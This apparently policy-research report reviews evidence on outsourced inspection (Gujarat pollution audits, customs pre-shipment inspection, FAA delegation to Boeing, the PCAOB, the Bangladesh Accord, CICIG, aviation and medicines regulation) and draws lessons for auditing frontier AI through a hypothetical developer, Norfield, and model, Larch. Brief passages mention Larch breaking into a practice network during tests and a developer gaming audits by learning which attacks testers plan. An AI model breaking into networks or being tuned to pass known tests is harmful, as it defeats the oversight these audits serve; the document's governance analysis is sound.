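During the audit trial, the same team tested whether more government inspections would help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how the board doubled the rate of inspection at one group of plants and sent inspectors on the extra visits at random. J-PAL, the research centre that supported the trial, gives the sample as 960 plants in its summary of the same title. The plants that got the extra visits complied only slightly better than the rest.

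Doubling inspections did less than expected, probably because the random visits went to the wrong plants. Duflo and colleagues found that officials, when free to choose, concentrated on the plants they suspected: half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Simulations based on the trial suggest that inspections chosen by officials reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In the 2014 working paper, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one, because inspectors were less likely to visit an extreme polluter.

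Gujarat's officials therefore knew which plants to inspect, a valuable skill that no auditor was supplying. But they had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and the simulations suggest that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. Honest auditors could have supplied that information, so in this case the auditors and a capable agency would each have made the other more useful.

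The two trials don't conflict about randomness, because they tested it on different decisions. Choosing at random which auditor visits a plant makes sense, because the plant might otherwise pick a lenient one, but it makes much less sense to choose at random which plants get the most attention. If Norfield and five rivals each had an assigned auditor, an official who had heard worrying things about Larch should still be able to send the testers back to it.

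### Private inspection of imports

Customs fraud often consists of an importer understating a shipment's value and bribing a customs officer to ignore the lie. Yang (2008) reports in *Can Enforcement Backfire?* that more than fifty developing countries, starting with Indonesia in 1985, have hired private companies to inspect goods before they leave the exporting country. The inspectors check the type, quantity and value of the goods and send their findings to the importing government, usually for a fee of about 1% of the goods' value. In most programmes the government pays, and its finance ministry or central bank supervises the company. But customs officers still collect the duty and can disregard the inspectors' reports.

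On average, the programmes seem to have raised revenue. In a companion article, *Integrity for Hire*, Yang compared countries before and after they hired inspectors and found large increases in import duties, with little change in other taxes. Over the first five years, the extra duties were 2.6 times the cost of the inspections. Governments chose when to start a programme, and some of the increase may have come from other customs reforms made at the same time. A general improvement in tax collection is a less likely explanation, because it would have raised other taxes too.

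Yang's study of the Philippines is less encouraging. The Philippine government paid for inspections from 1987 to 2000. For a time, they covered imports from only nine Asian countries and territories, and only shipments worth at least $5,000. Importers avoided inspection by splitting large shipments or declaring a value just below the threshold. The government lowered the threshold to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November. Imports from all other countries remained exempt, which gave Yang a comparison group.

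The trick with small shipments became less common, but importers sent more goods to export processing zones, where manufacturers could bring in materials without duty or inspection. The zones' share of imports from the nine covered places rose from 4.9% to 9.1%, while their share of imports from elsewhere rose only from 5.2% to 5.7%. Taking the three ways of avoiding inspection together, Yang couldn't reject the possibility that the stricter rule had changed nothing. The shift was larger for goods with high tariffs, which suggests that importers wanted to avoid the duty and not just the delay of an inspection. Some of them may have done so legally, by moving a real factory into a zone.

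The lower threshold also cost more than it brought in. Each inspection cost the government at least $225, which is more than the duty on any shipment worth less than about $1,260 at the average tariff of 17.8%. Yang estimates these effects over the 15 months after the change:

| Effect on the Philippine government | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Extra duty from shipments that importers could no longer disguise | +21.9 |
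| Inspections avoided when goods moved elsewhere | +2.7 |
| Fees for inspecting small shipments | −28.0 |
| Duty lost, almost all of it to export processing zones | −33.3 |
| Net effect | −36.8 |

(The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

A rule about AI audits could have the same weakness. If it covered only models sold to the public, Norfield could keep its most dangerous model for internal use, where no auditor would see it. Officials would have to notice such a shift themselves, because each auditor knows only about the models it receives. In the Philippines, anyone with the shipment records could have spotted the growth of the zones within months.

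Results also varied between countries. *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption* (Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga, 2006) found that private inspection reduced under-reporting of import values in the Philippines but increased it in Argentina and Indonesia. An earlier version of the paper found no significant effect in Indonesia, so the Indonesian result looks fragile. In the paper's theoretical model, too, inspection can either reduce or increase fraud. For example, a corrupt customs officer who reads an honest inspection report knows exactly how much duty the importer is trying to avoid, and can ask for a bigger bribe.

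Later evidence from Madagascar suggests that outside advice can help, but also that corrupt officials can adapt to it. *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* found that when customs inspectors received a third party's estimate of a suspicious shipment's value, fraud reports rose by 21.7 percentage points and tax collection by 5.2 percentage points. Fernandes, Raballand and Rijkers (2020) looked at how Madagascar's main port matched shipments with inspectors. Official rules called for random assignment, but someone was steering certain shipments to certain inspectors, who cleared them quickly and seldom found fraud. Tax revenue from those shipments would have been 27% higher without the tampering. When the government had a third party assign the inspectors, a new kind of manipulation appeared. If California assigns AI auditors, it would be wise to expect similar manipulation and to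 keep records that let someone check whether the assignments were random.

### Customs agencies after the inspectors

Private inspection did little to improve customs agencies. Inspection companies passed on few skills and little technology, and some governments depended on expensive contracts for many years. Governments did better when they also worked hard to reform customs directly. *Integrity in Customs* suggests that the record was poor partly because governments sometimes hired inspectors as a quick way around corrupt officials, without dealing with the corruption. An inspector hired for that purpose has no reason to train the officials, and the finance ministry may prefer to keep those officials out of the way.

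The Philippines ended its private inspection programme in 2000. In 2019 its customs officers were still opening 27% of shipments, many of them low-risk, and reformers were trying to reduce the opportunities for bribery and win back public trust. So much else happened in those 19 years that it would be wrong to blame the old contracts for much of this, but they clearly didn't leave the customs agency able to manage without further reform.

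International trade rules first regulated private inspection and later restricted it. A World Trade Organization agreement sets procedures and deadlines for inspections and provides an independent body to settle disputes between importers and inspection companies, according to the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration. The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, bars members from requiring pre-shipment inspections to determine the tariff category or customs value of goods, though developing countries can take extra time to comply. Governments may still hire companies to help customs in other ways, and the industry has moved towards services that support customs officers instead of replacing them.

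The WTO rule forces governments to take back a central customs task even if they are not ready. That could push a government to train its officers, or it could leave them doing badly what a private company used to do fairly well. There is too little evidence on customs performance after the contracts ended to say which happened more often.

### Boeing and delegated aircraft certification

Before an airline in the United States can fly a new type of aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part itself, so for decades it has authorised manufacturers' engineers to approve some of the work on its behalf. Originally the FAA chose these engineers individually, and they reported to it. In 2009 Boeing joined a system called Organization Designation Authorization, in which the FAA authorised the company, and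 the company chose and managed the engineers. By the late 2010s Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

Boeing paid these engineers, so they weren't fully independent enforcers. An independent auditor should have more freedom to report bad news. But any agency that delegates technical work would recognize the FAA's problem of having to judge the work of a much larger group of people who knew the product better than it did.

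The 737 MAX had new software, known as MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated it was climbing too steeply. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and key FAA engineers didn't know how it now worked. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered it on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported on the certification in October 2019. It found that the FAA's engineers knew too little about the software to assess it independently and that the office overseeing Boeing had too few experienced specialists. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA. A House of Representatives committee reached similar conclusions in 2020 and also blamed Boeing for withholding crucial information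 from the FAA and from pilots.

The FAA had the legal power to examine MCAS in as much detail as it liked, but it had too few people who understood the software, and those people didn't get the information that would have worried them. Banking regulators had a similar problem with banks' risk models before 2008.

Whether delegation displaced the FAA's capacity is less clear. Congress repeatedly pushed the agency to delegate more, including in a law that took effect weeks before the first crash, and aircraft companies can generally pay engineers more than the government can. Without delegation, the FAA might have hired hundreds more engineers, or it might have approved aircraft very slowly with the engineers it had. American air travel became very safe during the decades of delegation, which counts against the claim that delegation is bound to fail. Delegation seems to have worked well while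 the FAA could still recognise when it needed to check something itself, which it apparently could not do with MCAS.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now approves each person whom a manufacturer appoints to its unit, and the company's managers may not interfere with that person's work for the FAA. The manufacturer must tell the agency about safety-critical systems, and the agency must examine new and critical features itself before it can delegate decisions about them. The act also authorised money for more specialists. Delegation continued because the FAA still couldn't have done all the work. Change inside Boeing was slow. In 2024 an expert panel required by the act found that some of the company's appointed engineers could still face retaliation.

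The FAA also took back the routine work of confirming that each finished aircraft matches its certified design. It took over this check for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's overall authority for three years, and from September it let Boeing do some of the final checks again, with the company and the FAA taking alternate weeks. Alternating costs more than full delegation, but it keeps FAA inspectors in practice and lets them compare their findings with Boeing's from the week before. A similar arrangement would be useful for an agency that relied on outside AI testers.

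### The board that inspects company auditors

A company listed on an American stock exchange must hire an accounting firm to audit its accounts. Before 2002, accounting firms also reviewed each other. One big firm, Deloitte, gave a clean report to another, Arthur Andersen, which had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. Deloitte gave that report around the time Enron collapsed in a huge accounting fraud.

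Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation with legal power to register audit firms, set standards, inspect their work and fine them. It inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The act didn't require companies to change auditors regularly, although Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had supported this. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but an audit firm can't choose or pay its PCAOB inspector. A compulsory fee on listed companies and securities brokers funds the board, and the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget and rules.

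Inspections seem to improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States, some of which had auditors in countries that blocked inspections by the US audit oversight board. Auditors who faced inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) compared companies whose auditors came under inspection at different times. They found that share prices reacted more strongly to a company's earnings once its auditor was subject to inspection, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Neither study assigned inspections at random, and countries that blocked them may differ in other ways, but the two studies used different comparisons and reached similar conclusions.

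The board still found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. It picks many of them because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

A scandal at KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, shows how a company can undermine an inspector by hiring its staff. After doing badly in inspections, KPMG hired several people from the board that inspected its audits. They obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to examine, and KPMG staff reworked some of the files before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The same could happen if Norfield hired a tester who knew which attacks an agency would try on Larch next month. Banning testers from taking such jobs for a year would help less than it seems, unless the agency also changed its tests.

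Whether the board built or displaced government capacity depends partly on whether the board counts as part of the government. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government for constitutional purposes. On that view, the United States built a large new corps of inspectors and made the board legally private so that it could pay higher salaries. If the board is instead considered private, the SEC has come to depend on an outside body for nearly all inspection of audit firms. The SEC still has its own accountants and investigators, and can overrule the board.

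The board's future is less secure than its record might suggest. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC, but the provision violated the Senate's rules for budget bills. The SEC's chairman then pushed out the head of the board, and by early 2026 the board had new leadership and a smaller budget. If the board had closed, the SEC would have needed to rehire the board's inspectors quickly. Some people have proposed a similar board for AI auditors, and its designers would have to decide where the inspectors would go if a later government closed it.

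### How the cases compare with AI

The table shows who paid and who checked the work in each case. Gujarat's old and new rules have separate rows because their results were so different.

| Case | Who paid the inspector | Who checked the inspector | What researchers or investigators found | What became of the public agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The board in theory, hardly anyone in practice | 29% of readings falsely showed compliance | Officials largely ignored the reports |
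| Gujarat, new rules | A central fund | Engineering colleges | False passes fell by about 80%; the dirtiest plants cleaned up | Board later took up random assignment |
| Customs | Usually the government | Finance ministry or central bank | Revenue rose on average; results varied by country | Agencies gained few skills; some governments stayed dependent |
| Aircraft | The manufacturer | A small FAA office | FAA engineers didn't understand a critical system | FAA hired specialists and took back some work |
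| Company accounts | The audited company | The PCAOB | Auditors who faced inspection reported more problems | SEC relies on the board for inspections |

In all of these cases, the government still needed to know whether the inspections were any good. Who paid the inspectors mattered less than one might expect. Listed companies pay their own auditors, and inspecting those auditors still improved the audits, while the Philippine government paid its inspectors and still lost money when it extended their work to small shipments. Repeat checks seem to matter more. They worked in Gujarat because the colleges could repeat a measurement at the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

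AI has no settled standard of that kind. If an auditor reports that Larch broke into the practice network once in twenty attempts and a second team gets four break-ins, the auditor may have been careless, or the second team may have written better prompts. If the second team had the auditor's prompts and software, it could repeat the original test exactly before trying its own, which would reduce the uncertainty. But until there is an agreed standard, a bonus for accuracy like Gujarat's would mostly reward auditors for agreeing with whoever re-checked their work.

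The small number of frontier developers makes auditors harder to compare but easier to check. Gujarat had enough plants to compare auditors fairly and pay them by rank, whereas an auditor with two AI clients might look bad only because one client's models were harder to test. But an agency overseeing six developers could repeat part of every audit instead of re-checking a random fifth of them, and its staff would soon have worked on the models of every leading company.

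The speed of AI development is probably the greatest difficulty. A PCAOB inspector can still learn something useful from last year's audit, because accounts don't change much from one year to the next. A year after Larch's release, Norfield may have replaced it twice. FAA engineers had decades of experience with earlier aircraft and still missed a change to one piece of software in a familiar design. An AI agency whose staff had last tested a model two years ago would be in a much weaker position, so it would need to take part in the testing continually.

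## What happened when foreign or international bodies enforced rules inside a country?

Foreign enforcers often got good results while they were active, but the country's own ability to enforce rules afterwards varied a lot. Aviation audits have probably done the most for governments' own capacity, because they grade the national regulator, and a bad grade costs the country's airlines money. In Bangladesh, foreign clothing brands made factories safer, while the state's inspectorate grew but stayed weak. A UN-backed commission helped Guatemala's prosecutors become far more capable, but hostile politicians later drove many of them out. Medicines regulators have saved time by using each other's work, though few researchers have measured how this affected their expertise.

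Only one study here, from Bangladesh, used random assignment, and it measured what factories did. The evidence about governments comes from comparisons between countries and from case histories, which can't rule out other causes.

### The Bangladesh Accord and the government's inspectors

In April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories near Dhaka, collapsed and killed 1,134 workers. More than 200 mostly European brands then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with trade unions. The brands made legally enforceable commitments, including to stop buying from any factory that refused to operate safely. The Accord's engineers inspected about 1,700 factories. Some American retailers objected to the unions' role and to binding arbitration, and formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which covered another 600 to 700 factories. The government took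 responsibility for 1,549 others, with support from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency.

Bangladesh had foreign and domestic enforcement at the same time. *Challenges of Industrial Safety in the Post-Accord-Alliance Era* (Moazzem and Mostofa, 2021) reported how many of the known hazards the factories had fixed by spring 2021.

| Type of hazard | Fixed in Accord factories | Fixed in government-supervised factories |
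|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 57% |
| Fire | 98% | 58% |
| Structural | 92% | 43% |

The gap is large, but the government also had a harder job. According to Centre for Policy Dialogue's *Emerging Concerns of Occupational Safety and Health of the RMG Industry* (2023), the factories the government oversaw were mostly in rented buildings, had little access to credit, and sold mainly to buyers outside Europe and North America who didn't press them to make repairs. The government's remediation unit also took on factories that the brands had given up on. Moazzem and Mostofa count 123 that the Accord had terminated and 180 that the Alliance had suspended. The Accord also handed over 100 factories that had finished their repairs, so the unit received some of the easiest cases as well as many of the hardest. Something similar could happen in AI if private auditors dropped their most difficult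 clients and left them to a small public agency.

Other weaknesses came from the government itself. The unit had too few engineers and too little long-term funding, outside pressure made it hard to publish inspection reports, and inspectors had no power to impose penalties on the spot.

### Who took over from the Accord

The Accord's first agreement ended in 2018. A transitional agreement was supposed to keep its engineers in Bangladesh until local regulators met "a set of rigorous readiness conditions", The Daily Star reported. The plan was sensible in principle because it tied the engineers' departure to the government's ability to do the work. But the government insisted it was ready, and the country's courts could close the Accord's office whatever the engineers thought. The Accord left in May 2020 after a long legal battle.

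The Accord's engineers went to a new private non-profit company rather than to the state. The RMG Sustainability Council ("RMG" stands for ready-made garments) inherited all the staff, equipment and functions of the Accord's Bangladesh office on 1 June 2020, according to International Accord's *RSC*. The government licenses the council, but factory owners, brands and unions each have six seats on its board, which cut the unions' share of power from half under the Accord to a third. Two global unions announced that they would leave in June 2021 because the council had abandoned independent monitoring of the brands, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*. A new International Accord later that year kept the brands legally bound.

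Bangladesh therefore kept a good deal of expertise, most of it outside the government. The council reported in January 2023 that its 1,828 factories had fixed 91% of the hazards from their first inspections. Three months earlier, the 659 factories still active under the government, out of an original 1,549, had fixed 54%.

Accident figures don't clearly show whether safety got worse after the handover. Moazzem and Mostofa counted 45 accidents reported in newspapers in the three years to April 2018 and 46 in the next three. The Centre for Policy Dialogue cites figures of 2 deaths in the industry in 2019, 1 in 2020 and 13 in 2021, but a single bad fire can change such small numbers.

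The government's inspectorate improved in some ways. The ILO trained 160 labour inspectors in 2015 and 2016, and the Centre for Policy Dialogue says the inspectorate now has more and better inspectors, though still too few. But its inspections of garment factories fell from 6,227 in the 2020–21 fiscal year to 3,560 in the next, for reasons the think tank couldn't establish. According to BSS's *Nazrul for institutional strengthening to enforce labour laws* (2026), an adviser to the prime minister said in April 2026 that about 436 inspectors were responsible for more than 83,000 factories and other establishments, which is about 190 per inspector.

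Unions doubt that the inspectors do their work properly. In *Bangladesh’s roadmap is stalling*, IndustriALL questions whether 441 inspectors could meaningfully carry out the 85 inspections a day that the government claimed. That rate is possible, since it means roughly one inspection per inspector each working week. More worryingly, the Centre for Policy Dialogue reports allegations that inspectors don't inspect as their mandate requires, and finds that the agency has no department to evaluate its own performance.

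No study has estimated how Bangladesh's inspectorate would have developed without the Accord, so any judgement about whether the Accord built or displaced the state's capacity is speculative. The inspectorate is larger than it was before Rana Plaza, but the disaster would have forced some reform anyway, and foreign governments paid for much of the training. The Accord showed Bangladeshi engineers how to run a serious inspection programme, but it may also have reduced the pressure for further reform by making the country's most visible exporters safer. It clearly substituted for the state in the factories it covered, and still does through its successor. The current Bangladesh agreement expires on 31 December 2026, and the International Accord's *13 Years after Rana Plaza* said in April that brands and unions were preparing to negotiate its renewal.

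### A randomized test of enforcement by foreign buyers

Bangladesh's 2013 labour law required factories with at least 50 workers to form a safety committee of managers and workers. The government did little to enforce the requirement. By mid-2017 only 210 of the 1,549 factories under its supervision had a committee, according to J-PAL's *Foreign multinational enforcement of local workplace safety laws in Bangladesh*.

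In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau tested what happened when the Alliance's 29 foreign buyers enforced the requirement themselves. She worked with 84 factories that employed nearly 92,000 people and had a committee at least on paper. In 2017 she randomly assigned 41 to enter the Alliance's programme and the other 43 to join after the study. The Alliance trained four committee members at each of the 41 factories for two days, approved a plan of required activities, and for six months demanded evidence that the committee had carried out each one. A factory that repeatedly failed to provide this evidence risked suspension by all 29 buyers.

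Towards the end of the programme, 56% of the factories in it had done at least one risk assessment, compared with 15% of the others. An index of compliance with the committee law rose by 0.22 standard deviations, and an index of safety conditions and awareness by 0.16. The share of workers who visited the factory clinic fell by about 15%. Recorded injuries rose slightly, probably because workers became more willing to report minor ones. Boudreau found no harm to wages, employment or productivity.

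Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations in the better-managed half of the factories and by only 0.08 in the other half, where workers also became less satisfied with their jobs. Enforcement evidently works better when the company knows how to respond. This is encouraging for AI audits if frontier developers are well run, but discouraging if the most careless developer is also the worst managed.

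The improvement in compliance persisted three to four months after the intensive monitoring ended. The safety improvement had halved, and what remained could have been due to chance. Factories in the comparison group had improved too, perhaps because they expected to be monitored intensively later. The Alliance also continued its general monitoring, so the study doesn't show what factories would have done if the buyers had left altogether.

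This is strong evidence that foreign companies can enforce a domestic law, but not evidence about the government's own ability to enforce it. Boudreau calls the long-term effect on state capacity "a priori ambiguous". Factories with working committees should be easier for inspectors to regulate later. But in the buyers' programme, as she describes it, inspectors had no part in the enforcement, so they had little chance to learn from it.

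### Private monitoring where the state is stronger

Toffel, Short and Ouellet's *Codes in Context* compared how well factories in different countries followed brands' codes of conduct. Suppliers complied more where domestic labour law was strict and the state took an active part in ILO treaties. This suggests that private monitors cannot fully replace a state, because if they could, compliance should be about the same under weak labour law as under strong law. Their earlier working paper, *Reinforcing Regulatory Regimes*, also linked better compliance to press freedom and active campaigning groups.

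The comparison fits the idea that public and private enforcement help each other, and it counts against treating private codes as a remedy for a weak state. But it doesn't prove that strict labour laws made the private codes more effective. Countries with such laws may also have richer companies, better managers or more skilled workers, and any of these could raise compliance with or without an auditor.

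Amengual (2010), in *Complementary Labor Regulation*, studied factories in the Dominican Republic that faced both state inspectors and auditors enforcing foreign buyers' codes. Nobody coordinated the two groups, but their work became complementary because they had different strengths. An AI agency and an auditor might complement each other in a similar way, with the agency using its legal powers and the auditor its technical skill. But both might overlook a problem if each assumes the other is handling it.

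The Dominican Republic also shows that foreign pressure can make a government invest in its own staff. Schrank (2018), in *Professionalization and Probity in a Patrimonial State*, found that policymakers responded to such pressure by strengthening a system of skilled labour inspectors who use their own judgement. Much of the pressure came from labour standards that the United States attached to trade. Colombia expanded its labour inspectorate at American request during trade negotiations, and registered companies, but not unregistered ones, complied more with labour law for each additional inspector. In both countries, foreigners asked for better inspectors, but the state still carried out the inspections.

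The results in Indonesia were more mixed. *Reinforcing the State* (Amengual and Chirot, 2016) examined Better Work, a programme of the ILO and the World Bank's International Finance Corporation that monitors garment factories. It compared how the programme handled disputes over minimum wages and over fixed-term contracts, where the law was ambiguous or weakly enforced. Better Work strengthened the state's own regulation only when workers organised and pressed officials to act, and the programme also had enough support from governments, employers and others to insist on an authoritative reading of the rules.

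Simply sending employers to a government office did little good. Better Work's research summary, *Towards Reinforcement*, warns that requiring employers to deal with weak state institutions can create openings for corruption. An official who must sign a form before a factory can export could demand a bribe for signing it. So could an official whose signature Norfield needed on an audit of Larch, if nobody checked why she had signed.

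### Guatemala's international commission against impunity

The International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG) worked on the state's own cases from 2007 to 2019 to help the country prosecute criminal networks with links to officials. Some of these networks dated from the civil war that ended in 1996. The United Nations appointed the commission's head, and foreign donors funded it.

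An earlier plan would have let a foreign body prosecute cases, but Guatemala's Constitutional Court objected in 2004. The International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG) therefore had to work through Guatemalan institutions. Its investigators gathered evidence with a special unit of the national prosecution service, later called FECI. The commission could join a criminal case as a second prosecutor, but national prosecutors had to bring the charges and Guatemalan judges decided the cases. CICIG also helped the country adopt or start using wiretaps, witness protection, deals with informants, and special courts for dangerous cases.

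The Constitutional Court's objection may have done more than anything else to build Guatemala's domestic capacity. A foreign commission with its own prosecutors might have won cases faster, but because CICIG needed a Guatemalan partner at every step, local prosecutors got years of practice in cases they had never been able to bring before.

The best-known example began in April 2015, when the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG) and Guatemalan prosecutors exposed a customs fraud ring called La Línea. Officials took bribes to reduce import duties, and investigators had recordings of their phone calls. The vice president resigned in May and President Otto Pérez Molina in September. By the time CICIG closed, it had helped bring more than 120 cases and win more than 400 convictions.

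Some researchers have also tried to measure CICIG's effect on violence. Guatemala's murder rate fell from about 46 per 100,000 people in 2009 to about 22 in 2018. The International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, compared Guatemala in 2018 with a composite of similar countries and estimated that the commission had helped prevent more than 4,500 murders over ten years. The political scientists Guillermo Trejo and Camilo Nieto-Matiz later credited the joint prosecutions with a sustained fall in murders. These comparisons depend heavily on which countries go into the composite. Guatemala also reformed its police and forensic work in the same years. The murder rate didn't jump after the commission left, so either its effect lasted or murders were falling partly for other reasons.

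The commission lost its political support after it investigated President Jimmy Morales over illegal campaign funding. In 2017 he tried to expel its head, the Colombian lawyer Iván Velásquez, and in 2018 he refused to renew its mandate, which ran out in September 2019.

FECI kept working for almost two years after its foreign partner, CICIG, left, which shows that the local prosecutors had learned to do at least some of the work. In July 2021, Attorney General Consuelo Porras dismissed the unit's chief, Juan Francisco Sandoval, and he fled the country within hours. Dozens of prosecutors and judges eventually went into exile, and some who stayed went to prison. Under new leadership, FECI investigated former anti-corruption prosecutors and a newspaper publisher. In 2023 it tried to suspend the party of Bernardo Arévalo, who won that year's presidential election. Even so, a Guatemalan court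 convicted Pérez Molina and his vice president over La Línea in December 2022, more than three years after CICIG left.

An evaluation at the end of 2020 would probably have found that CICIG had built a great deal of capacity, but two years later much of it was gone. Dependence on foreigners does not fully explain the loss, since the prosecutors could work without CICIG and lost their jobs partly because they did. But CICIG's success created powerful enemies, and the country had no protection for local staff once the commission left. FECI's legal powers and staff posts also outlasted the people who had used them against corruption. A government that acquires the skill and authority to shut down an AI model could likewise use them against a developer it dislikes, so an agency's safeguards matter as well as its ability.

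### Aviation audits that grade the regulator

An aviation audit can give a whole country a bad grade even if all of its airlines fly safely. America's FAA has run such audits since 1992 under its International Aviation Safety Assessment programme. The audits check whether a foreign aviation authority meets the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. A country whose authority meets them is in Category 1. If the country falls to Category 2, its airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add any, and American airlines can't sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

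ICAO runs its own audits of a country's aviation laws, its technical staff, how it licenses and inspects airlines, and whether it makes them fix problems. ICAO publishes scores and can declare a "significant safety concern".

These auditors check whether the regulator can do its work, but they don't do that work themselves, and they leave the country to fix what is missing. Airlines lose money in the meantime, so they become a powerful domestic lobby for hiring inspectors. India and Thailand both recovered from a downgrade, at very different speeds.

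| | India | Thailand |
|---|---|---|
| First serious warning | ICAO audit, December 2012 | ICAO audit, January 2015 |
| A central problem | Too few full-time flight inspectors | Poor checks on airlines before certifying them |
| FAA downgrade | January 2014 | December 2015 |
| Main response | 75 new posts for flight operations inspectors | A new aviation authority, with British experts to help re-certify airlines |
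| Return to Category 1 | April 2015 | April 2025 |

India's regulator had relied heavily on pilots borrowed from the airlines it was supposed to oversee. An experienced pilot could earn far more at an airline than in the civil service, so the government offered new inspectors better pay. India was back in Category 1 within 15 months.

The longer-term results of these audits are less impressive. India's ICAO score rose from about 70% in 2018 to about 86% in 2022, and the FAA confirmed its Category 1 rating in 2023. But in August 2025, two months after an Air India crash killed 260 people, a parliamentary committee reported that nearly half of the regulator's posts were vacant. Nothing has shown that the vacancies caused the crash. The audits evidently pushed India to meet a minimum standard but did much less to keep the regulator staffed once it had passed.

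Thailand tried a more thorough reform. Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai airlines within months of the ICAO audit, and in June 2015 ICAO red-flagged the country on its website. That October the government split up its aviation department and created the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand, which had more freedom to set salaries. It then hired the consulting arm of Britain's aviation regulator to help re-examine the airlines that flew abroad. Thai inspectors worked on the same cases while the new authority recruited and trained more inspectors.

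ICAO lifted its red flag in October 2017, but Thailand failed a reassessment by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2019 and needed six more years to return to Category 1. Foreign experts could help clear a backlog of airline certificates in about two years, while the authority took almost a decade to satisfy the FAA. The pandemic probably accounts for some of the delay. The Thai approach still seems good for an agency that urgently needs AI testers, because hiring outsiders gave the authority's own staff time to learn.

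India and Thailand are also among the countries most likely to respond well to a bad grade, because both have big airlines and tourist industries with a lot to lose. Bangladesh fell to Category 2 in 2009 and was still there in 2025, even though its national airline wanted to resume flights to New York. A government can learn from a bad grade what it needs to fix, but it doesn't get the money to fix it, and a bad grade would put no pressure on an island with no airline. An AI scheme that certified countries would need a penalty or reward that mattered to them.

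It is also hard to estimate how much of the recovery was due to the audits. Both countries might have hired more inspectors anyway, because passenger numbers were growing fast. But the timing suggests that the downgrades mattered a great deal, especially in India, where the cabinet approved the 75 posts only days before the FAA announced its decision.

### Medicines and reliance on other regulators

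Most small countries can't fully review every new medicine. A complete application can run to many thousands of pages, and assessing it takes chemists, doctors and statisticians. So their regulators rely on foreign assessments. The World Health Organization (WHO) encourages this but says in its 2021 guidance that each regulator remains responsible for its own decisions.

Singapore's medicines regulator does less review itself when foreign regulators have already approved a medicine. If none has, its reviewers carry out a full evaluation, with a target of 270 working days. If at least one has, they do a shorter review, with a target of 180 working days. If two or more regulators that Singapore especially trusts have approved it, they mainly verify those regulators' findings, with a target of 60 working days. This frees skilled reviewers for the medicines that need them most. In 2022 Singapore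 became one of the first countries to reach the top level of the WHO's scale for medicines regulators.

That scale has four maturity levels. A country at level 1 has only some parts of a regulatory system, at level 2 a developing system, at level 3 a stable one that works well, and at level 4 an advanced one that keeps improving. WHO assessors use more than 250 indicators, which cover the approval of new products, inspections, laboratory tests and reports of side effects. About 70% of countries are below level 3. As in aviation, the grade can affect companies, because a vaccine maker can't get WHO approval to supply UN agencies unless its home regulator is good enough.

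Singapore's regulator relies heavily on foreign assessments and still has great expertise, but a rich state with excellent universities would probably have had a good regulator anyway. In 2013 the regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia, which have less money, began to review medicines jointly in a scheme called ZaZiBoNA. One country's reviewers write the first assessment, another country's check it, and all of them discuss it before each government makes its own decision. Officials who would otherwise have waited for a foreign report help to write the assessment instead. Zimbabwe reached level 3 in 2024, but the other three founders had not done so by the end of that year, so joint work did not guarantee a strong regulator.

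Britain's experience suggests that doing assessments for others can help pay for expertise. The European Union divides the review of new medicines among its members' regulators and pays them for it. Before Brexit, the British regulator did a large share of this work. After losing the work and the income, it planned in 2021 to cut about a fifth of its staff. Since 2024 it has had a fast procedure for approving medicines that trusted foreign regulators have already approved. The cuts came before this procedure, so relying on foreign approvals didn't cause them, but it may make it easier to keep a smaller staff than to rebuild the old one.

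Researchers have mostly measured how much faster medicines are approved when regulators rely on outside reviews. Finding out whether this frees local experts for other work or replaces them would require following reviewers for years, recording how they used the time they saved, and testing whether they could still assess a difficult application alone. Such evidence is scarce. The cases suggest that the answer depends on whether the government keeps the staff and gives them other work, which the finance ministry may decide before the regulator does.

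A country has to do some of that other work itself. In 2022 about 70 children died in the Gambia after taking cough syrups that contained toxic industrial chemicals. The syrups came from India, and the Gambia had no laboratory that could test them. A foreign regulator's opinion of a medicine's formula would not have protected anyone against a contaminated batch. In a 2020 article on small states, Charles Preston and colleagues recommended that these states rely on others for most approvals and use their limited staff to monitor their own markets. On that advice, the island's two officials should leave testing Larch to someone else and learn to recognize when it is failing on their own power grid.

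## Do private AI evaluators add to governments' expertise or draw it away?

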